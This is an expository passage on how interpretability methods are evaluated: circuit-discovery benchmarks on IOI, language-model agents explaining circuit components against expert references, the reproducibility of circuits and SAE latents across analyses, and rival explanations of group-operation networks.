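Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeated the comparison on IOI with newer methods. Their toolkit, CircuitKIT, runs different circuit-finding methods and scores the results in the same way. They took the 15 highest-scoring nodes from each method and counted how many were among 15 published heads. They also measured how well each method's circuit reproduced the behaviour, where 1 means as well as the full network:

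| Method | Behaviour, patching | Behaviour, zero ablation | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 of 15 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 of 15 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 of 15 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 of 15 |

The three EAP methods are fast because they use gradients to estimate the effects of activation patching. IBCircuit learns which components to keep, and CD-T tracks each component's contribution forward through the network. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that ACDC's result is not a fair measure of its search, because they had to convert its output, a set of edges that varies in size, into a fixed number of nodes.

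The EAP methods have a recall of 0.60 or 0.67, and their precision is the same because both lists have 15 entries. This is far better than chance, since 15 randomly chosen nodes would include only one or two of the published heads. The question is why methods that fully reproduce the behaviour miss a third or more of the published heads.

One possible explanation is that the methods are at fault and a perfect patching score is too easy to get. The scored circuit is much larger than 15 nodes. At the setting Seth and colleagues used, the toolkit kept 70% of the nodes in the models for which they give counts, which would be about 109 of the 156 nodes in GPT-2 small. A random subgraph of the same size reached about half of EAP-IG's score on this task. The zero-ablation column also casts doubt on the perfect scores, because EAP-GP found the most published heads but its circuit reproduced only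 22% of the behaviour under that test.

Seth and colleagues used such scores to decide which parts of a Llama model to delete. On a test of yes-or-no questions, selectors with higher patching scores tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78 over ten selectors). This result comes from one model and one task, but it suggests that reproducing a behaviour doesn't require ranking the components well.

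The reference may instead be at fault. Recall on the docstring circuit was initially 0.63, very close to these figures, and two of the three misses were errors in the reference. On IOI, backup name movers could cause a similar gap even if the reference contains no errors. A gradient measured in the intact network assigns little importance to a head that matters only after other heads have failed. Wang and colleagues might include such a head to explain how the network responds to damage, while a method for finding what drives the normal output would leave it out.

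CD-T's zero is the clearest case of a mismatch in what the two lists can contain. Its top 15 nodes included all twelve of GPT-2 small's MLP layers, which all count as wrong against a reference made only of attention heads. They would presumably count as right against the version that Conmy and colleagues built, which includes MLP layers. But CD-T's other three nodes were heads outside the reference, so it did miss the heads that the EAP methods and Wang and colleagues agreed on.

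Part of the gap probably comes from the comparison itself. The circuit that reproduces the behaviour may contain all 15 heads on the shorter published list, with some ranked below the top 15. The full published circuit has 26 heads, so some of the EAP methods' apparent mistakes could be published heads that the shorter list omits. EAP used one of its 15 places for an MLP layer, so between 9 and 14 of its choices could be in the full circuit.

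One could decide between the readings by keeping only the 15 nodes that a method chose, then only the 15 published heads, and comparing how well each set performs the task. If the published heads did clearly better, the method would have missed something important. The experiment used a single random seed, and each head changes recall by 0.07, so the difference between EAP and EAP-GP is not evidence that either method is better.

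### Agents marked against experts

Finding the components is only the first half of a circuit analysis. Someone then has to work out what each component does, and researchers have begun to hand this job to language models. Haklay and colleagues tested how well it goes by collecting six published analyses and asking a system built on Claude Opus 4.1 to reproduce their explanations:

| Model | Task | Groups | Components |
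|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 6 | 18 heads |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than | 2 | 8 heads and 4 MLP layers |
| GPT-2 small | Acronyms | 3 | 8 heads |
| GPT-2 medium | Coloured objects | 3 | 27 heads |
| Pythia-160M | IOI | 7 | 14 heads |
| LLaMA-7B | Entity tracking | 4 | 64 heads |

The system received the components and 20 example prompts. For each component, an agent could look at what the head attended to, translate intermediate activations into likely next words, and patch activations. It proposed three to five hypotheses in each round and designed experiments to distinguish them. For instance, it tried a sentence in which Sarah "talked to" someone instead, to see whether a head in the IOI circuit was specific to giving. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total, about 14 per component.

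Haklay and colleagues compared this with a one-shot system, in which Claude got a fixed set of results from the same tools and explained each component in a single pass. They used three measures of accuracy. The first, component functionality accuracy, is the share of single-component descriptions that a judge, GPT-5, matched to the right expert description. The other two, described in the section on computing scores, measure whether the descriptions of groups of components were right and whether the groups had the right members.

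Both systems did fairly well, though neither consistently matched the experts. The agent could test its ideas but did no better overall than the one-shot system. The scores are based only on the final answer, so a lucky guess scores the same as an identical answer reached through careful experiments.

Some disagreements turned out to come from faults in the experts' labels. The published analysis of Pythia-160M describes one head, the seventh in the third layer, as a previous-token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text. It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. That is still a strong tendency, since each passage has many other tokens, and the label may fit IOI sentences better than ordinary text. But an agent that reported "attends to the previous token less than half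 the time" would probably have lost the point, even though its description was more accurate than the reference.

A similar problem appeared in entity tracking, a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one. According to the published analysis, a large group of heads fetches the answer, but both systems found that several of these heads didn't do so consistently.

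### Memory and evidence

The systems could also have known the answers in advance. When asked to describe the IOI circuit without running any experiments, Claude listed 17 different heads with their layers, numbers and roles. Even if one or two are wrong, this is a recall of about 0.6 against the 26 published heads. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit.

Nothing in the analyses made this obvious. Claude never said that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. One exception was a one-shot explanation of a name mover, which used that term. Both systems also made mistakes on IOI despite effectively having the answers. For entity tracking, Claude didn't recall a published analysis, but there are few plausible ways to look up what is in a box, and the algorithm it guessed was close to the published one.

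To separate memory from evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results on IOI. They shuffled the values in each result and mixed them with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

At $\alpha=0$ the systems receive the true results, and at $\alpha=1$ they receive only shuffled results. A system that relied on memory alone should be equally accurate at every value of $\alpha$. Both systems' accuracy hardly changed up to $\alpha=0.7$ and then fell substantially.

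The fall shows that the evidence affected the systems' answers. The flat stretch is harder to interpret, because the systems may have relied on memory, or they may have picked out the true pattern despite the noise, since it recurs across prompts while shuffling puts the false peaks in different places. Memory may still have contributed a lot to the original score, because a system may remember the circuit and yet defer to experimental results that contradict it. The experiment therefore supports Haklay and colleagues' conclusion that memory can't explain everything, but it doesn't show how much of the original score memory explains.

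### A score that needs no experts

Haklay and colleagues then proposed a way to score groups of heads without an expert analysis. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped the weights that decide where a head attends (called KQ) and, separately, the weights that decide what it writes (called OV), and defined the distance between two heads as

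$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the predictions moved. They then computed the silhouette score of each grouping. For one head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the grouping's score is the average over heads. It approaches 1 when groups are tight and well separated, and it is negative when heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

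| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which is independent evidence that their analyses captured something real. But the groups' scores are far from 1, and on the coloured objects task the groups are hardly coherent. The agent's best run scored higher than the experts on three tasks. Some of that advantage may be luck, because the run was the best of 15 groupings, but the published grouping is not always the most coherent one available.

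For four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree better with the experts. The exception was IOI in Pythia-160M, where the correlation was 0.03. That circuit also has the doubtful previous-token head, though this may be a coincidence.

Swapping two heads that hardly affect the output changes little, whatever the heads do, so unimportant heads will look alike under this score. The score also doesn't measure whether the description of a group is correct. Haklay and colleagues offer it only as a proof of concept.

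### Roles taken from a program

For their main test in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers from InterpBench instead of published analyses. Researchers had trained each network in this collection to contain a chosen circuit. Each circuit implements a known program, so Khan and colleagues could trace its components back to the program's variables and work out what each one does. They annotated 163 components by hand with a short description and one of five tags. In their version of the X-Proportion network, for example, the MLP layer that marks each "x" is tagged as an indicator, and the head that averages the marks as an aggregator. They left out the collection's two IOI networks because of the risk of memorization.

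Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the network. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again. It sees the five tags only after it has finished investigating. Two language models judged the descriptions and the agent's account of the whole task, and the researchers kept the lower of the two scores.

| Model behind the agent | Correct tags | Description quality | Correct tasks | Code that ran |
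|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The tag scores overstate how well the agents did. Of the 163 components, 72 are "mappers", so an agent that always gave this answer would score 0.44. Qwen got two thirds of the tags right, but its descriptions scored only 0.25. The judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the agents tested. Keeping the lower of their two scores limits any favouritism, and the judges agreed well with human raters on a sample.

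According to Khan and colleagues, the stronger models usually started from hypotheses that fitted their observations but went wrong later because their tests were incomplete, their code crashed, or they never resolved their hypotheses. These circuits average only two components each, so an agent that struggles with them is unlikely to manage a circuit of 26 heads unaided.

To test HyVE on a naturally trained model, the researchers gave it ten components that an earlier study had found to add three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Claude explained eight correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. The earlier study was again the reference, so memorization is a concern here too.

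### Experts as a standard to beat

A published answer can also set a standard of performance that a method may meet with a different component. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find the latent that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, among the 131,072 latents of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT. The standard for each of the 20 concepts was an expert latent from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE latents. Some expert latents were ready-made steering presets on the site, and people chose the others by comparing candidate latents on texts with and without the concept.

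The agents wrote their own test texts, saw which latents were active on them, and submitted one latent per concept. Tan and colleagues scored it on texts and prompts that the agents hadn't seen. The activation score measures how well the latent separates texts that express the concept from texts that don't, including difficult cases such as English texts about Portuguese:

$$\text{activation}=100\times\max(0,\;2\,\text{AUC}-1)$$

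For the steering score, they added the latent's direction to the model's activations while it generated text. A judge rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the output expressed the concept. The score is the improvement over ordinary output or output steered with a random direction, whichever is higher, as a percentage of the maximum of 4. A third score compares the ranks of the agent's latent and the expert's latent among all latents on texts with the concept.

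| | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Expert latents | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Best agent on this score | 92.91 (Kimi K3) | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) |

The best agents came close to the experts at finding latents that detect a concept. An activation score of 92.91 corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of 0.965, compared with 0.995 for the experts. On steering, the agents achieved little more than half the experts' effect.

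Tan and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to find latents that influence the model. But the comparison is uneven. The agents' experimental tool measured only activations, so they could not test steering before submitting a latent, while some of the expert latents were on the website because people use them for steering. Tan and colleagues also adjusted the strength of the intervention for the agents' latents so that the output didn't degenerate too often, but kept it fixed for the expert latents. Agents might well narrow the gap if they could run the experiment on which they are scored.

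Still, this design gives an agent full credit for finding a different latent that works as well as the expert's, whereas a test of recall against an answer key would count that latent as a miss. The rank score even allows the agent to beat the expert.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a published circuit has 26 heads, but four of them do nothing for the task and six heads that matter are missing. A method that returned exactly the 28 heads that matter would include 22 of the published heads, giving it a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.79. A language model that recited the paper would score 1.00 on both. Above a certain level, closer agreement with the reference means reproducing its errors. Nobody knows where that level is for IOI, so a recall of 0.67 can't be converted into a share of the true circuit.

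Agreement between two analyses is better evidence when they could easily have produced different results. Memorization makes different results almost impossible, and shared methods make them less likely. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on 50 sentences from one of Wang and colleagues' templates, and both teams relied on activation patching. If that template or technique exaggerates the role of some head, both analyses are likely to include that head. The match still shows that an automated search can reproduce much of what took researchers a long time to find by hand, which was Conmy and colleagues' main question.

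Researchers need to run further experiments before they can judge a method by its low agreement with a published circuit. The head that ACDC added to the docstring circuit looked like a false positive until Heimersheim and Janiak found that the circuit worked better with it. A method that returned their eight original heads would have had perfect recall and precision, even though two of those heads were irrelevant.

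## Repeated analyses of the same model

A published circuit depends on its discoverers' choices about which prompts to use, how to ablate, how to measure the behaviour and when to stop adding parts. Other competent researchers might have chosen differently. To test how much these choices affect the result, researchers can repeat the analysis on the same model with other defensible choices and score the results against each other. They use the same scores as before, such as the Jaccard overlap of two circuits or the share of latents that two SAEs have in common, but treat neither result as the right answer.

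### One task under thousands of settings

Mahale ran the largest set of repeated analyses, in a single-author preprint from August 2026 that covers only the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The motivation was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how these systems reach decisions. A circuit is useful for this documentation only if a second analyst would have produced a compatible one.

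The grid crossed seven choices: the objective for ranking edges, the type of ablation, the source of the replacement values, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt template and the random sample of prompts. All the options came from published implementations, and Mahale registered the plan before the main run. One ranking objective crashed on this task, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 produced a result.

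A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about where in the model most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications lead to different claims. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications lead to claim $c$, it is

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of specifications, and "late layers, sparse" came from another 28.5%. The evaluation metric was the most influential choice, but the flip rate was still 59.4% when the metric was held fixed. The choice of random prompt sample made almost no difference.

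The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges, but this figure reflects differences in size at least as much as differences in content. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a difference in size alone can make the overlap low. According to Mahale's counts, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of all pairs, which limits their overlap to at most 4%.

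Size also explains much of the contradiction between "early" and "late". All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the same claim. Judging by the counts, this was almost certainly "early layers, distributed", so these circuits account for most instances of that claim. Mahale therefore removed size from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size. The flip rate was then 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold set in advance.

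Even this figure averages very different cases. The largest circuits always led to the same claim as others of the same size. Among circuits of equal size with fewer than 5,000 edges, about 45% of pairs led to different claims when the claim could be any of the original nine.

### Random circuits as a baseline

Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random sets of edges of the same sizes to judge whether the discovered circuits carry any information. The flip rate was 73.2% for the discovered circuits and 67.7% for the random ones, so the discovered circuits appeared to be less consistent than the random ones.

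Comparing flip rates between circuits of different sizes is misleading because the claim depends on which components a circuit touches. A random circuit of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 components, so it always leads to the same claim. These circuits therefore agree perfectly, but their agreement is not evidence of where the behaviour is located. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the order reversed, and the discovered circuits had a lower flip rate (27.5%) than the random ones (42.3%).

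| Edges in the circuit | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

The reversal comes mainly from the smallest circuits, because more than half of all equal-size pairs are pairs of 10-edge circuits. It shows that these circuits are more consistent than chance. For circuits of 500 edges or more, random edges produce claims that are too uniform to be a useful baseline.

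### Different circuits with similar accuracy

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only the words in the prompts. In their main task, copying, the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some other tokens, then "A B C", and should predict "D". They sorted tokens into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a fifth condition with a natural mixture. They ran ACDC on three separate samples of prompts for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

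Circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. The overlap between circuits from different bands was 0.01 to 0.03 lower. Repeating the search with new words from the same band was therefore enough to produce most of the variation.

The circuits generally worked on other word-frequency bands too, with some exceptions. In the largest model, circuits found with common words reached only 72% accuracy on rare words, while circuits found with rare words reached 92% on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, circuits also transferred well between bands, but the rare-word circuits were neither larger nor consistently better.

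The researchers then looked for edges shared across the five conditions. In the largest model, the edges that ACDC selected in all five retained only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges selected in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest, which the researchers excluded because it performed the task poorly.

They also added one band's specific edges to the strict core. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.76 on that band and by 0.73 on the others, so the added edges were hardly specialised. However, in all five models the rise on that band equals the gap between the core and the full circuit. The researchers may have added every circuit edge outside the core, even though they describe the added edges as unique to one band. If so, this test mostly repeats the finding that whole circuits transfer.

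A transfer test is informative only if it can fail. The researchers checked this with the six small transformers described earlier, in which the rules for copying and for answering from memory rely on different groups of components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, and circuits for different rules by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect a clean separation, though it might still miss a partial one in a pretrained model.

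The results also depend on how strictly one tests a circuit. Keeping every outgoing edge of the selected nodes raised the accuracy of the largest model's strict core from about 0.12 to about 0.97, which is the gain of 85 percentage points mentioned earlier. This lenient test restores connections that the search removed, so it makes an incomplete circuit look complete and the differences between circuits seem unimportant.

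### Whether the two studies conflict

Mahale regards this work as the strongest objection to the flip rate. If the search picks one of many equivalent circuits, the flip rate only measures which one it picked. To test this, Mahale recorded which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts on average, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

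$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement one would expect from the circuits' accuracies alone. Kappa was 0.015, and Mahale concluded that the circuits were functionally uncorrelated.

But Bayat Makou and colleagues report similar values in an appendix. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts, yet kappa was close to zero for circuits from the same band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands. The two studies differ less in their measurements than in their criteria for treating two functions as the same.

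Suppose two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts and their errors are independent. They agree on 82% of prompts, but kappa is zero even though they are equally accurate. The larger Pythia models rarely make mistakes on the copying task, so many of the circuits' errors must come from what the search removed. Two circuits that contain the same main mechanism but are missing different supporting edges could easily fail on different prompts, so a low kappa is weak evidence that two circuits use different mechanisms.

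Successful transfer is also weak evidence of a single mechanism, because two different mechanisms would both transfer if each could copy any word. The core of edges found in most conditions and the effect of removing a circuit are better evidence. Removing a circuit left the model with an accuracy of at most 0.44%, whereas a second, fully separate mechanism should have kept working.

| | Mahale | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
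|---|---|---|
| Main task | Predicting the recipient's name | Copying a token |
| Models | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
| What varied | Seven analytic choices | Word frequency and sample |
| Search | Gradient-based ranking | ACDC |
| Circuit sizes | 10 to 10,000 edges | Similar within each model |
| Circuit accuracy | 0.51 to 0.95, by size | 0.80 to 0.97 in the four larger models |
| Jaccard overlap | Median 0.04 | Averages of 0.37 to 0.80 |

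Mahale's smallest circuits were right on only about 51% of prompts. If an answer counts as right when the correct name scores higher than the wrong one, these circuits performed near chance, and random guessing gives a kappa of zero. The search method may be partly responsible. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' tests on the four larger models, circuits found by a gradient-based ranking retained only 2–15% of the models' accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same sizes retained 79–99%.

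Poor circuits can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's most accurate ones. Another possible cause is the choice of test prompts. Kappa is meaningful only if both circuits are tested on the same prompts, but the random seeds in Mahale's grid select different ones. If each circuit was tested only on its own sample, kappa across seeds would be near zero whatever the circuits computed. The same problem could explain why, in the other study, circuits from the same band had a lower kappa than circuits from different bands, since two circuits from the same band always come from different samples.

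A decisive experiment would apply both search methods to both tasks, keep only circuits of equal size that perform nearly as well as the full model, and test them on the same prompts. It should also run each circuit twice with different replacement values, because kappa between two different circuits can't be expected to exceed kappa between two runs of the same circuit. If the edges common to most of these circuits recovered the behaviour, the circuits would probably be versions of one mechanism. If a circuit kept working after researchers removed the edges of another, the model would have more than one mechanism for the behaviour.

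Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M, one of the five models in the other study. The replication keeps the IOI task and the gradient-based search, so it can't settle this question. But the practical complaint doesn't depend on the answer, because even if all the circuits contained the same mechanism, a regulator could receive one filing that credits the early layers and another that credits the late ones.

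### SAE latents across random seeds

The same question applies to SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched latents one-to-one between SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

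Two SAEs trained on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Agreement decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training.

Latents without a counterpart could still be meaningful. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only about 0.1. On average, though, latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had better descriptions.

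These figures limit how good the SAEs can be. Suppose that the layer has a definite set of features, and that two latents that correctly represent the same feature always count as shared. If every latent in all nine SAEs is correct, the latents unique to one SAE represent at least 9 × 0.35 = 3.15 times as many features as one SAE has latents. The shared latents add at least another 0.65, for a total of at least 3.8, so each SAE would have a recall of at most 26%. An SAE could have a much higher recall only if many of the latents were wrong.

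Song and colleagues think researchers should make consistency a goal. If the same latents reappeared in every run, people could reuse earlier descriptions for each new SAE, and other teams could check findings about individual latents. They measure consistency by computing the MCC between two learned dictionaries, rather than between a learned dictionary and a reference. TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations reached an MCC of 0.80.

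The 0.80 figure looks much better than 30% or 42%, but it is an average similarity. If 60% of the matched pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest had 0.55, the average would also be 0.80. The studies also disagree about which SAE design is more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK far more consistent than a standard SAE on synthetic data, while Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK on GPT-2. In the synthetic test, TopK had the correct number of latents and the correct number of active ones, which are unknown for a real model.

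Unstable latents may matter less than one would expect from their number. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that they contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, they tend to occupy the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run. For example, one SAE might describe a plane with two perpendicular directions, and another might use the same two directions rotated by 45 degrees. No latent would recur at a threshold of 0.9, although both pairs of directions would span the same plane.

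### Similar scores, different latents

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Training tokens | Same partner twice, BatchTopK | Shared, BatchTopK | Shared, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
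| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

By 25 to 50 million tokens, the SAEs often scored close to the reference on reconstruction and several other standard tests. An SAE can therefore perform like another on these tests and still share fewer than a third of its latents. The number of shared latents rose steadily with more data, but scores for automated interpretability and editing showed no clear trend.

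The missing data may not be the only reason for the low overlap. Two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens might also differ considerably if they started from different weights, as the results for Pythia and Llama suggest.

On the other hand, the SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues compared probably started from the same weights. They describe three example pairs, and in two of these the latent has the same position in both dictionaries (number 2782 matches number 2782, for example). With more than 16,000 latents, this would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. Some latents may therefore have matched the same partner twice because both had moved only part of the way from a common starting direction. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all began from the same random seed. An earlier study matched their latents across layers, and its positive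 results may depend on the shared seed.

### Consistent errors

SAEs with different starting weights can learn the same wrong dictionary if it has a lower training loss than the correct one. In the earlier example of "dog" and "animal", a dictionary that merges the "dog" direction with the "animal" direction has the lower loss. If two runs learned this dictionary, their MCC with each other would be 1, but each would have an MCC of 0.85 with the reference and a recall of 1/2 at a threshold of 0.9.

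Song and colleagues checked consistency against a planted dictionary and found that agreement between runs rose along with recovery of the true features. But they chose the active features of each sample at random, so no feature implied another. Nothing in their data therefore favored merging features in this way, and the check couldn't show whether consistency is still a good guide to recovery when the data do favor merging.

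### Scoring against a single run

When analyses disagree this much, a reference from only one of them sets a misleading standard. Suppose the reference is one ACDC circuit for copying in the largest Pythia model. A second ACDC circuit of the same size, found with new words from the same band, would typically have a Jaccard overlap of 0.39 with it, which corresponds to a recall and precision of 0.56. A new method with a recall of 0.56 would therefore agree with the reference as well as two ACDC runs agree with each other. For the Pythia SAEs, the corresponding figure is 0.42, a recall that would look like a failure to readers who didn't know how closely repeated analyses agree.

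Researchers can build a more stable reference by combining several runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend using at least three runs and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. In their experiments, this raised the circuits' accuracy by about five percentage points. Requiring an edge to appear in every run can be too strict. If two routes through the network do the same job, some runs may keep only the first and others only the second, so the combined reference contains neither. With three or more such routes, even a majority rule can leave them all out.

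For SAEs, *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across seeds and presenting the latents as one valid approximate decomposition. A reference made only of latents that recur in every run would be more stable, but it would favour common features. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that failed to recur were the ones that fired least often. A method that correctly found rare features would therefore lose precision against such a reference.

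## Cases in which interpreters disagreed

Researchers who study the same kind of network can also reach conflicting analyses even when they agree on most of the measurements. Sometimes they disagree about a fact, which an experiment can settle, as a test on 150 passages of text did for the supposed previous-token head in Pythia-160M. In other cases they describe the same facts at different levels, or want different amounts of evidence before they accept an explanation. Choosing a reference is harder in these cases because both sides can be right about what they saw.

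### Two explanations of one kind of network

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) both studied small networks that learn to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that one can carry out one after another and undo, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network has one hidden layer of neurons. It takes two rearrangements, $x$ and $y$, and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing $y$ and then $x$.

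Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement by a matrix, so that combining two rearrangements means multiplying their matrices. Chughtai and colleagues noticed that each neuron's weights were combinations of entries from one such family of matrices. They concluded that the network converts $x$ and $y$ into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with every candidate answer.

Stander and colleagues instead noticed that each neuron singles out a set of answers. For five objects, a typical set contains the 24 rearrangements that move 2 to 4. If the right answer is in the neuron's set, the contributions of $x$ and $y$ to the neuron cancel. If they don't cancel, the neuron can fire, and its output then favours answers outside the set. On this account, the network narrows down the answer by ruling out sets, without multiplying matrices.

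A reference based on one account would contain a matrix product, while a reference based on the other would contain tests of set membership. A method that perfectly recovered one reference would have zero recall against the other.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts described individual neurons correctly but didn't explain how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained how the network carries out the multiplication step. Stander and colleagues hadn't explained why a neuron's inputs don't also nearly cancel on many answers outside its set. The network would perform badly if they did.

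The missing structure is a set of vectors that the matrices merely swap around. For five objects, the simplest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. The network has a neuron for every pair of these vectors, $b$ and $b'$ (or several neurons that together act as one). Up to scale, the neuron's input is

$$b^\top\rho(x)\,a-a^\top\rho(y)\,b'$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the matrix for $x$, and $a$ is a fixed vector that all 25 pairs share. Suppose $b'$ is the vector for 2 and $b$ is the vector for 4. If doing $y$ and then $x$ moves 2 to 4, the two terms are equal and the neuron stays silent.

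When the neuron fires, it changes the score of each candidate $z$ in proportion to $-b^\top\rho(z)\,b'$. If $b$ and $b'$ have length 1, this quantity is −1 for the 24 candidates that move 2 to 4 and +1/4 for the other 96. The right answer never loses points, because the neurons that could lower its score are exactly the ones that don't fire. A wrong answer normally loses points from at least one neuron that fires.

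Both earlier observations follow from this. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse for a single set of input weights. If the weights have both properties that the earlier studies reported, they must have the form that the new account requires. Two families of four-dimensional matrices are available for five objects, and Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that networks learn one much more often than the other. The new account explains this difference. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the common family and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common family and 100 for the rare one.

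### Proving accuracy from an explanation

The two earlier explanations were also appealing, so the appeal of a new one that incorporates both does not show that it is correct. Wu and colleagues therefore used a method from Gross and colleagues (2024) to turn explanations into proofs about the network's accuracy.

A program receives the network's weights and an explanation of them. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far that network scores the right answer above the best wrong one. It then calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can deviate from the idealized ones. If the right answer leads by 5 points and the deviation can erase at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. If the deviation could erase 6 points, the program has proved nothing about that input. The share of inputs with a proof is a lower bound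 on the real network's accuracy.

Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements of five objects gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding. An explanation therefore also has to save time. In the new account, the idealized network treats all input pairs alike, so the program can check it by running it once. The total time then grows with the square of the group's size instead of the cube, and for five objects it falls from 2.20 seconds to 0.75 on average.

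By design, the program's bound can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever explanation the program receives. A false explanation produces an idealized network that is far from the real one, and the proof fails. Nobody has to decide beforehand which components are right, so the method can compare rival explanations without a reference.

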